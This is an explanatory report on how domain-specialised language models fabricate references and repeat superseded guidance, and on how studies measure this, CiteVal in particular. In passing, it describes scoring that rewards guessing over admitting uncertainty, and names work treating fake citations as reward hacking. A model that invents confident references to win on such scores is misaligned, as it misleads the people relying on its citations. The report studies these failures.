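# Fabricated references and outdated guidance in domain-specialised language models

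## Specialised models, references and outdated guidance

A domain-specialised language model is a general language model that its developers have trained further on the texts or tasks of one field, such as medicine, or of science as a whole. They hope that more exposure to a field's literature will lead the model to make fewer mistakes about it. Two such mistakes are citing a paper that does not exist and giving outdated advice in the same tone as current advice.

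### How a specialised model is made

Developers make a specialised model by adapting a general-purpose one, called the base model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model keeps no separate copies of its training documents, so anything it reproduces about a paper without looking it up comes from the weights.

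Developers commonly specialise such a model through continued pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and some use both. Continued pretraining extends the model's next-word training with text from the field. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions or instructions paired with desired answers. Roughly speaking, developers use continued pretraining to add knowledge and fine-tuning to shape how the model responds to requests.

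SciLitLLM went through both stages. In *SciLitLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) started from Qwen2.5, an open general-purpose model, in sizes of 7 and 14 billion weights. They extracted the text from PDFs of 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 research papers, and used another language model to repair the resulting spelling and layout errors. They then scored the text for educational value with a small classifier and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. They added 11 billion tokens of general text so that the model would keep its general knowledge, and trained on the whole mixture once. For instruction training, they used about 93,000 science exercises written by GPT-4o, 70,000 more from an existing collection called SciRIFF, and 3 million general ones.

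When cleaning their data, Li and colleagues wanted to filter out low-information passages, and they named reference lists and garbled text as examples. This is sensible for a model meant to understand papers, but it may discard some of the most useful pages for a model that people will later ask for references.

In *SciRIFF*, Wadden, Shi and colleagues (2024) built SciTulu without continued pretraining. They started with Tulu V2, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that already followed general instructions, and trained it on 35,357 science examples and an equal number of general ones. The general examples help keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the science examples alone, its average score on general tests fell from 47.8 to 33.3; with the mixture, it was 47.5. Each science example includes all or part of a paper in the prompt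 and sets a task that can be completed from that text, such as summarising it or judging whether an abstract supports a given claim.

"Trained on scientific data" can mean trained on billions of tokens of textbooks and journals, or on tens of thousands of exercises. Both recipes include science exercises in which the model answers questions about a supplied passage, which is quite different from naming a paper from memory.

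### Why a model can cite a paper that does not exist

A model works closed-book when it answers from its weights alone, without documents or search. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a reference fabricated under these conditions. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It attributed the article to Chitturi and three co-authors and gave a journal, volume, issue and page numbers. Some of the author names come from one real study, the opening of the title from another and the journal name from a third. The rest is invented.

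Next-word training makes this kind of splice likely. References have a very regular form, and a model sees so many in training that it reproduces the form almost without fail. But it can't work out which title goes with which authors, or a volume number from the surname Chitturi. It can only get such details right if they appeared together in its training data, probably several times. Where they did not, the model still has good estimates of which surnames, title words and journals tend to occur together in marketing, and stringing likely ones together produces text that looks just like a reference.

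Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the intuition into a bound. They compared writing with the easier job of judging. Take a mixture of plausible statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random false ones, and use the model as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid ones,

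error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For references, |V|/|E| is also tiny because anyone can compose a vast number of believable false references for every real paper. The bound therefore depends mainly on the judging error. A model that could not tell real references from false ones at all would misjudge half of them, and the bound would approach 100%.

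A related result concerns arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. After pretraining, a model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appears exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Many papers are like those birthdays because few other documents mention them. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chat models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

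A model could avoid inventing references by declining to supply one. Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do this because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score, and a developer who tunes a model for high scores ends up tuning it to guess.

### Four ways a reference can fail

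A reference to a non-existent paper is the most conspicuous failure, and the easiest to check for. Three others need more work.

| Failure | What is wrong | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The title matches no work that the checking procedure can find | A search of bibliographic databases |
| Metadata error | The work is real, but an author, year, journal or identifier is wrong | A comparison with the real record, field by field |
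| Unsupported claim | The work is real but does not support the claim attached to it | Reading the work |
| Superseded source | The work is real and supports the claim, but later work has replaced its conclusion | Finding out what came afterwards |

People use "hallucinated citation" for more than one of these, and the choice can change a headline figure completely. In Niimi's main experiment GPT-4.1 supplied 100 references across twenty computer-science topics. Fifteen were correct throughout, 68 pointed to real papers but got some of the metadata wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The same output is therefore 17% wrong or 85% wrong, depending on whether metadata errors count. (The prompt had explicitly allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank.)

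Whether a reference is classed as fabricated depends on the search used to check it, because databases have gaps. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) therefore uses a separate category, "unresolved", for references that are neither clearly fabricated nor reliably verifiable.

There is much less evidence on unsupported claims, since checking them requires somebody to read the papers. In a small check reported in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), an annotator went through 115 references from SciTulu and a general-purpose Llama model and found that 35 were real. Ten of those 35 were irrelevant to the topic, all of them in the arts and humanities. A reference can be on topic without supporting the claim it is cited for, so the number that failed to support the text could well be higher than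 ten. The sample came from the best- and worst-scoring topics, so it doesn't give a general rate.

### When a real source has gone out of date

Superseded guidance is a recommendation that its issuer, or later evidence, has replaced. The clearest cases are in medicine, largely because of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews (studies that collect and weigh the trials on a single question). Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear and dates each version, so readers can see when a conclusion changed.

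Some doctors prescribe low-dose antibiotics for months to children who keep getting urinary tract infections, to prevent the next one. Cochrane first published its review of the practice, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*, in 2001. The 2006 version included eight studies with 618 children and concluded that large, well-designed trials were needed to establish whether the treatment works. The 2011 update included twelve studies with 1,557 children. Across all the trials against placebo or no treatment, the effect on infections with symptoms was still uncertain, but in the trials at low risk of bias, antibiotics cut the risk by about a third (risk ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.95). The update reported a small benefit, to be weighed against the danger of resistant bacteria. The 2019 version, with sixteen studies and 2,036 children,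 concluded slightly more cautiously that the antibiotics may help and the benefit may be small. It advises keeping them for children at high risk.

A model that tells a parent there is too little evidence to say is thus repeating the 2006 position. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, use this review to introduce MedChangeQA, a set of 512 medical questions on which Cochrane's verdict changed between versions. They date the "not enough information" verdict to 2011, but the sentence they quote is the conclusion of the 2006 version, which the 2011 update had already replaced. This ordinary human error in the metadata makes the old answer look current for eight years longer than it was.

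Their paper also contains an answer whose reference would pass almost any check. They asked Mistral 24B, a general-purpose model, whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. It said they do and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. That review is real, supports the answer and called for a change in practice.

By 2023, however, Cochrane had replaced it. The update, *Probiotics for prevention of necrotising enterocolitis*, covered 60 trials with 11,156 infants. It found that probiotics may cut the risk by nearly half, but rated the certainty of that finding as low, reported little or no effect in the most premature babies, and called for further large trials to inform practice. Mistral released its model in January 2025, about a year and a half later. The newer review does not flatly contradict the model's answer, but the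 answer's confidence is out of date, and a parent or junior doctor who followed up the reference would find the same confidence there.

### The stakes, and two disputes

Fabricated references have already reached the scientific record in large numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some titles always fail to match any database because of formatting faults and obscure sources, so they took the rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued until December. Peer review removed few unmatched references. In a group of biology preprints, 85.3% of them were still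 there in the published articles. Zhao and colleagues think real papers are more often cited for claims they do not make, but they did not try to count those cases. Because the audit measures the excess across whole collections, it does not identify which models wrote the false references and cannot show whether specialised models are responsible for more or fewer than their share.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven specialised models with their base models and found that the specialised model did worse on references in every pair, as measured by CiteVal, a score that checks whether cited works exist. They see this as a challenge to the idea that training on a field's literature makes a model more reliable about that field. But the seven models differ in training method and data, as they acknowledge, and most of the test was essentially closed-book, even for models built to work with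 documents. Researchers can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the loss comes from specialisation itself or from particular training methods and a test that does not suit them.

The other dispute is about how to fix outdated answers. One approach is to change the model's weights, through further training or by editing individual facts. The alternative, retrieval, is to find documents when a question is asked and give them to the model with the question. Retraining only moves the training cutoff, the date after which a model's data contains little or nothing, and guidance will keep changing after the new date. Retrieval avoids that problem if the search finds the 2023 review rather than the 2014 one, and if the model's answer follows the document rather than the older version in its weights.

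## How fabricated references are counted

The finding that specialised models do worse on references than their base models is based on one score, CiteVal. Any such score depends on what the researchers ask the model, where they look for its references and how close a match they require, and some of these choices change the result a great deal.

### From prompt to verdict

Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked each model to write a 200-word paragraph, without references, on each of 2,500 scientific concepts. They then gave each paragraph back to the model and asked for supporting references in APA format, providing two samples. The 7-billion-parameter versions of SciTulu and its base, Tulu V2, often copied the sample references. The researchers discarded these copies and recorded those answers as containing no references.

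The measured rate of fabricated references depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, as well as on the model. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models, nine of them trained to follow instructions. In those nine, an estimated 34% of answers contained at least one fabricated reference when the prompt was just the question, 45% when it also asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, and 74% when it instead asked for at least two academic citations. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, saw a similar tendency in 36 documents from four commercial systems, where stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, restricting Claude Sonnet to papers from a recent span of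 years cut its share of verified references from 38% to 12%.

Next, a program has to pick the references out of the answer and split each one into authors, year, title, journal and identifier. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used pattern-matching rules for this. In their hand check of 115 references, the rules split 87% correctly but got eleven titles wrong, and a wrong title can make the search miss a real paper.

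If a reference had a DOI (digital object identifier), the program checked that first, because this permanent code for a publication can quickly confirm that the work exists. It looked up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of DOIs and their publication records, and compared the registered title with the cited one. Only six of the 115 references had a DOI, and all six were wrong. Five did not exist, and one belonged to a different paper. The program therefore relied mostly on a title search, which fetched Crossref's ten closest candidates and kept the best.

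Real references often differ slightly from the database record, in a subtitle or a hyphen, so the comparison has to be approximate, or "fuzzy". One common measure starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer title)

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in its citation checker. For a 60-character title, a threshold of 90 allows six edits. A title with a missing hyphen therefore passes, but so does a title with one wrong six-letter word, and that title may belong to a different paper or to none.

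Abu Ahmad and colleagues set their threshold at 90% on a similar measure. They counted a reference as real if either the DOI or the title search found a match that close, and as hallucinated otherwise. The hand check showed that the program had passed 31 real references (true positives) and rejected 73 invented ones (true negatives). It had also passed eight invented references (false positives) and rejected three real ones (false negatives), so it was right 90% of the time. These counts imply 34 real references, one fewer than the 35 reported elsewhere in the paper.

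They tried two other thresholds on the same sample. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts, as is the range for 95%, for which they report only accuracy and recall.

| Title threshold | Inventions passed | Real references rejected | Accuracy | Share called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 of 81 | 1 of 34 | 78% | 50% |
| 90% | 8 of 81 | 3 of 34 | 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 5 or 6 of 81 | 6 of 34 | 90% | about 71% |

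A hand check found that 70% of the references were fabricated. The choice of threshold alone could have moved the reported share from 50% to 71%. The 95% threshold comes closest to the hand count overall, but only because it rejects about as many real references as it accepts fabricated ones, and these errors may not cancel out for another model. At 90%, the program accepted about a tenth of the fabricated references as real, so a model that fabricated every reference would still appear to cite a few real papers.

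The sample also covers only two of the study's 18 models. Error rates could differ for the other 16, particularly if they garble titles more or less often.

### How CiteVal turns verdicts into a score

With the verdicts in hand, Abu Ahmad and colleagues could simply have reported the share of real references. They wanted to take quantity into account as well, because the models' averages ran from 0.2 references per prompt to 12.5. Suppose a model answers a prompt with n references, of which v are real. Then

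P = v/n

R@M = min(v/M, 1)

CiteVal = 2 × P × R@M / (P + R@M)

CiteVal is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. Precision, P, is the share of the references that are real. Recall, R@M, is the number of real references divided by M, the median number of references per prompt across all the models in the study, which was 5. Recall is capped at 1, so a sixth real reference doesn't raise it. For a response with n references, of which v are real, CiteVal is 2v/(n + 5) when v is at most 5. A model's score is its average CiteVal over all prompts.

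| References supplied | Real | P | R@5 | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

An answer with one real reference out of two is more precise than an answer with three out of ten, yet it ranks lower. Whether that is fair depends on how the reader uses the references. The longer list gives three real references instead of one to a reader who checks them all, but it puts seven false references instead of one into the essay of a reader who copies the list unchecked.

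The ranking also depends on the target. If the median had been 2, one out of two would score 0.50 and three out of ten 0.46, which would reverse their order. The median depends on which models are in the study, so CiteVal scores from two studies are comparable only if M is the same in both.

The formula also rewards guessing. If an answer has fewer than five real references, adding another raises its expected score whenever the chance that the new reference is real is more than half the current score. For example, an answer scoring 0.40 gains on average from adding a reference with a one-in-four chance of being real. An answer with no references scores zero, the same as one with five fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for this incentive. Here it puts five of the seven specialised models at a disadvantage, because they left more prompts without a reference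 than their base models did.

CiteVal does not check authors, year, journal or relevance, so it counts a reference with the right title and an invented author list as real. Abu Ahmad and colleagues left these fields out because a model's version often differs from Crossref's for innocent reasons, such as an abbreviated journal name or the year of a preprint (a version posted before journal publication). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found that 13% of the 997 papers they first sampled from four fields existed both as a preprint and in a published version, and in quantum computing 45% did. A strict comparison with one version would mark a correct reference to the other as wrong. The omission is therefore defensible, but it means that CiteVal tests only whether a title exists, not whether the reference is accurate.

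### Counting accuracy as well as existence

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed whether a reference existed separately from whether it was accurate. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference in full. They searched for each title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and reviewed by hand every result with a title similarity of 0.90 or more. They sorted the models' 24,518 responses into four groups.

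| Category | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and a supplied identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no supplied identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

They then compared the verifiable references with the real records. The journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. A model could shorten the list with "et al.", but the names it gave had to be correct and in order. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the real first author and made up the rest. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. A rule like CiteVal's, which requires only a matching title, would have counted about 43% of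 the same responses as real.

Models with similar rates of real references can also differ in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%. However, every field was correct in 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses, the best result in the study, compared with 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The difference is almost entirely in the author field, so checking only titles would give the two models similar scores.

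The absolute rates need some care because, in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication found in the published literature, and there may be no paper that fits some of those gaps. The overall figure also pools models with fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, and the five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%. The study shows how much a comparison based on titles alone could miss, but it does not show how specialisation affects accuracy, because all eight developers make general-purpose models.

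### When a wrong detail makes a reference false

Researchers also disagree about how much of a reference must be wrong before they call it fabricated. For example, a reference might have the exact title, year and journal of a real paper but list another real paper's authors and have no identifier. CiteVal accepts this reference because the title matches. Naboulsi counts it as fabricated because no work has that title and those authors, but treats a wrong year or journal as only a metadata error.

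*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses a weighted score instead. The title contributes up to 0.60, the authors up to 0.20, the year up to 0.15 and the venue up to 0.05. A reference that scores 0.85 or more is classified as "existing", one that scores below 0.60 as "fabricated", and anything in between as "unresolved". This reference scores 0.80, so it is "unresolved".

| Scheme | Verdict on the same reference |
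|---|---|
| CiteVal (Abu Ahmad and colleagues) | Real |
| Topaz and colleagues | Partial match |
| *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* | Unresolved |
| Khajavi and colleagues | Minor hallucination: real paper, wrong details |
| Naboulsi | Fabricated |

These verdicts on a reference with a real title but the wrong authors are all reasonable, since a reader could still find the paper from its title, but its real authors would get no credit. Because the verdicts differ, though, a model that often swaps authors would score well in one study and very badly in another.

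### What the denominator does

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Among the responses in which it did supply a reference, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of all its responses and almost never declined, so its rate is about 13% by either measure. Opus 4.8 therefore has a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5 across all responses, but a much higher one across responses that supply a reference.

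The rate of fabricated references over all responses gives the number to expect from a hundred requests. The rate over answered requests gives the chance that a reference is false once the model has supplied one. Anyone comparing a model that often declines to answer with one that rarely does needs both rates and the share of requests each model declined.

A low fabrication rate can also come from a model that rarely cites anything. In Naboulsi's experiment, OLMo 2 13B included a reference in only 5.3% of its answers before instruction training and in 76.3% afterwards. Naboulsi counts an answer without references as not fabricated, and therefore warns that the low rates before instruction training do not show greater care. They partly reflect the models' failure to do what the prompt asked.

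Studies also differ in the unit they count. Naboulsi counts whole answers, treating an answer as fabricated if it contains even one false reference. If each reference had an independent one-in-five chance of being false, about two-thirds of answers with five references would contain at least one false reference, so the same output could be reported as 20% or 67% fabricated. Rao and Callison-Burch count single fields within each bibliography entry. They gave three models web search and asked for complete entries for 931 known papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

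### Not found is not the same as fabricated

Because databases have gaps, a title that matches nothing may still be real. Running human references through the same search shows how often this happens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, did this with 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences. They removed sentences containing citations, had six models fill the gaps, and searched for both the original and the new references in Dimensions, a bibliographic database. The match rate was 86.7% for the human authors' references and between 39.5% and 81.9% for the models'. Counting every unmatched reference as fabricated would therefore have meant classifying 13% of the human authors' references as invented.

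They also had Claude Opus 4.8, with web search, check 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. For GPT-5.1, 21 were real papers that the original search had missed, 51 were real papers with garbled titles, and 28 were invented. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the numbers were 3, 24 and 73. If these shares hold for all the unmatched references, about 8% of GPT-5.1's references and 44% of Haiku's were invented. Haiku had twice as many unmatched references as GPT-5.1 but about five times as many invented ones. These figures are rough, because the samples were small and a language model did the checking, but they suggest that "not found" counts can overstate fabrication and understate the differences between models.

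Coverage varies by field, too. Academic indexes do not include American court decisions, so real cases will be missing from them. Naboulsi used a separate legal database, CourtListener, and labelled cases without a match there as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Across all three fields (law, medicine and science), the database checks labelled 21.7% of references real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. These labels matched the human labels for only 46% of a hand-checked sample. Naboulsi therefore used a language model with web search to check every reference that the databases had not confirmed.

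The databases also made the opposite error, confirming references that did not exist. Rechecking the doubtful confirmations raised the estimate for prompts that asked for citations from 57% to the 74% given earlier.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. In a hand check of 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear. For Claude Sonnet under the plainest prompt, the program labelled 38% of references existing, 16% fabricated and 46% unresolved. Its true fabrication rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 62%, assuming the other two labels were correct. Dividing the unresolved references in the proportions found by the hand check gives an estimate of about 37%. This adjustment raised every fabrication rate in the study but did not change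 the direction of the prompts' effects, so the comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Gaps in coverage distort the count of fabricated references most when nearly all the references are real. In their audit of published papers, Zhao and colleagues could not match 4.9% of references on the first pass. Removing items that were not academic works lowered this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. They then ran a last search in Google Scholar. Their final estimates of hallucinated references for August 2025 ranged from 0.21% in a biology archive to 1.91% in a social-science one.

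*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, uses a stricter test. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it also contains demonstrably false details. This avoids counting real but obscure works as hallucinated, but it misses fabricated references whose details nobody can prove false.

### How reliable the automatic checkers are

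Checking by hand is slow, so researchers and conferences increasingly use software. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested thirteen checkers on 1,119 bibliography entries already known to be sound or faulty. One checker only tested whether the DOI worked. The other twelve were language models that judged each entry without looking anything up. The false-positive rate, which is the share of sound entries that a checker wrongly flagged, ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The DOI test had the lowest rate but caught only 22% of the faulty entries. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate and caught 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% with a false-positive rate of 16%.

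When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, it caught 97% of faulty entries instead of 84%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging an entry only when several sources fail to find it or its details contradict the record, and having a person check entries that only one source fails to find. Their best results came from a rule-based program that passed only the uncertain entries to a language model. It caught 99% of faulty entries, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. However, they developed the program alongside the benchmark and describe the result as an upper bound.

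A checker's false-positive rate matters more when fewer references are false. If 2% are false, a plausible figure for conference submissions, only about one in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct. If 55% are false, as in the responses that Topaz and colleagues collected, nearly nine in ten would be. A checker that would be a nuisance to a conference can therefore be good enough for measuring what models produce closed-book. Recent papers are an exception. GPT-5.1, working without databases, wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, so it would overstate how often a model that cites new work fabricates references.

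A benchmark needs real references as well as fabricated ones to show how often a tool flags real references by mistake. The benchmark in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) contains only confirmed fabrications, and the paper acknowledges that a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

Checkers are better at detecting invented references than errors in the metadata of real ones. Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 real physics references. They left about a third unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to introduce metadata errors into another third and turn the rest into references to papers that do not exist. Their checker finds the closest real paper and has a language model compare the two records. It classified 88.9% of the test references correctly. It scored 98.3 out of 100 on invented references and 81.7 on metadata errors, using a measure that penalises both misses and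 false alarms. Counts of fabricated references are probably more dependable than counts of metadata errors, although references fabricated on request by one small model may be easier to detect than those that occur in ordinary use.

Models in the same study share a prompt, an index and a threshold, so many of these problems shrink when researchers compare a specialised model with its own base. They do not disappear if one of the pair declines more often, garbles more titles or supplies fewer references. To compare rates from different studies, a reader needs to know:

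- the exact prompt, including how many references it asks for and whether it allows the model to decline
- the model version, and whether it had access to search
- whether the rate counts fields, references or whole answers, and what happens to declined prompts (for CiteVal, also the value of M)
- which wrong details turn a metadata error into a fabrication
- the indexes, the date of the search and the threshold for matching titles
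- the share of references left unresolved
- how many real references the checker rejected, and how many inventions it passed, in a hand-checked sample from the same models and field

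## The case that scientific fine-tuning makes references less reliable

Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that the scientific model was less accurate about the literature than the general one in all seven pairs they tested. People who choose a scientific model probably expect it to be more accurate, so if the finding holds more widely, the extra training weakens an ability they are counting on.

### What the models had to do

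Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, contains 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For the first four fields, Abu Ahmad and colleagues searched a large collection of research papers for surveys and reviews with more than 100 citations. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, extract the main concept from each title and abstract, and one of them checked the results by hand. The search found too few reviews in the humanities, so they used 500 articles from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which means the arts and humanities category covers only philosophy.

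A subject with a well-cited review has plenty of real papers to cite. At least in the four science fields, then, a lack of papers on the topic cannot explain why a model invents references.

Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on every concept, then gave references for that paragraph in a second answer. All the models received the same prompts and no documents.

The seven specialised models belong to four families. SciTulu, SciLitLLM and S1-Base each come in two sizes, and OpenScholar comes in one, with 8 billion parameters. The first section described how SciTulu and SciLitLLM were trained. S1-Base's developers trained it on 170 million scientific documents and then on examples of scientific reasoning. OpenScholar's developers fine-tuned it on SciRIFF and 130,000 synthetic examples, and designed it to answer questions using a search over 45 million papers.

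### Seven pairs, seven falls

The table gives each model's mean CiteVal, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of references that exist with the number of real ones supplied.

| Base model | Specialised model | Base CiteVal | Specialised CiteVal | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B | SciTulu 7B | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.39 |
| Tulu-2-70B | SciTulu 70B | 0.300 | 0.177 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenScholar 8B | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.24 |
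| Qwen2.5-7B | SciLitLLM 7B | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SciLitLLM 14B | 0.323 | 0.278 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | S1-Base 8B | 0.274 | 0.164 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | S1-Base 32B | 0.373 | 0.231 | 0.51 |

The seven scores average 0.283 for the base models and 0.200 for the specialised ones, a fall of about 29%. The largest drop was in the Qwen3-32B pair. In an answer with five references, a CiteVal of 0.2 means that one is real, so this drop would take the model from nearly two real references to just over one. It also left S1-Base 32B with a lower score than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size.

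Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared the models in each pair using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each concept, the test subtracts one model's score from the other's. It sets ties aside and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring which model was ahead. It then adds up the ranks separately for the concepts on which the base model did better and those on which the specialised model did better. If the training had made no difference, the two totals should be about equal. In all seven pairs, chance would produce a gap as large as the one found less than once in a thousand times.

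The test doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve, which matters here because many answers score exactly zero. It can also detect differences that don't show up in the medians. Qwen2.5-14B and SciLitLLM 14B both have a median CiteVal of 0.200, but the base model was ahead when the researchers compared them concept by concept.

With 2,500 concepts, though, even a trivial fall can be statistically significant, so the effect size is more informative. It divides the difference between the two means by the typical spread of scores across concepts. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect is close to medium for both S1-Base models and the larger SciTulu, but below 0.2 for the two SciLitLLM models.

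Those two small falls deserve some caution. In five-reference answers, the drop of 0.038 for SciLitLLM 7B would mean about one fewer real reference in every five answers. The automatic checker accepts some invented references as real, and the manual check of its accuracy did not include either SciLitLLM model or its base. Slightly more errors in one model's favour could produce a gap of that size, but it would take a much larger imbalance to explain the S1-Base results. The 7-billion-parameter Tulu pair is also weak evidence, because Tulu-2-7B often copied the sample references from the prompt, so its score was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

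### Why the pairs matter more than the average

The seven general base models' scores for recalling references range from 0.059 to 0.400, a much wider gap than any that specialisation produced. OpenScholar scores 0.327, higher than five of the seven, so comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, would suggest that scientific training helps. Comparing it with its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows a loss instead.

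Comparing a specialised model with its own base model keeps size, architecture and original training data roughly constant. The remaining differences are the specialisation and anything else the developers changed at the same time.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also compared the two groups as a whole, and found a median CiteVal of 0.182 for the general models and zero for the specialised ones. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within pairs, because the nine general models include two Llama 2 chat models that are not the base in any of the seven pairs, and because one very poor model, such as SciTulu 7B at 0.013, could pull a whole group down. SciTulu's low score cannot explain why the other six specialised models scored below their own bases.

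If each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would fall about once in 128 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because three of the four families contribute two sizes of largely the same recipe. If we count families instead, all four fell, which would happen by luck about once in 16 tries. The tiny probabilities from the Wilcoxon tests show that these particular models would probably do worse on other concepts of the same kind, but they are very little evidence about an eighth scientific model with a different recipe.

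Even so, the practical argument is quite strong for somebody choosing a model. A researcher who can download S1-Base can also download Qwen3, and it makes no difference to that researcher whether the loss came from the scientific text, the exercises or some side effect of the training run. For naming papers from memory, the general model was the better choice in every pair. It was still not a good choice, since the best of these base models scored only 0.400. Sonar, a commercial general-purpose model that searches the web, had the highest score of all 18 models, at only 0.451.

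### The paragraphs themselves

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much of each 200-word paragraph was true, and these results were less consistent. They used two scores, both of which break a paragraph into single claims, look for relevant passages and use a language model to judge whether those passages support each claim. OpenFActScore checks claims against the review paper or encyclopedia article behind the concept, and penalises paragraphs with very few claims. VeriScore checks claims against Google search results, and also rewards a paragraph for making enough supported claims. The team ran VeriScore on only three of the pairs because of its cost.

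| Specialised model | OpenFActScore, base to specialised | VeriScore, base to specialised |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.627 to 0.632 | not run |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.656 to 0.655 | 0.662 to 0.653 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 to 0.628 | 0.604 to 0.629 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 to 0.598 | 0.594 to 0.549 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 to 0.604 | not run |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.671 to 0.605 | not run |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.660 to 0.608 | not run |

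OpenFActScore, which checks against the review papers, fell in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. VeriScore, which checks against the web, fell clearly in one pair, barely in another, and rose in the third. OpenScholar scored worse than its base against the review papers but better against the web.

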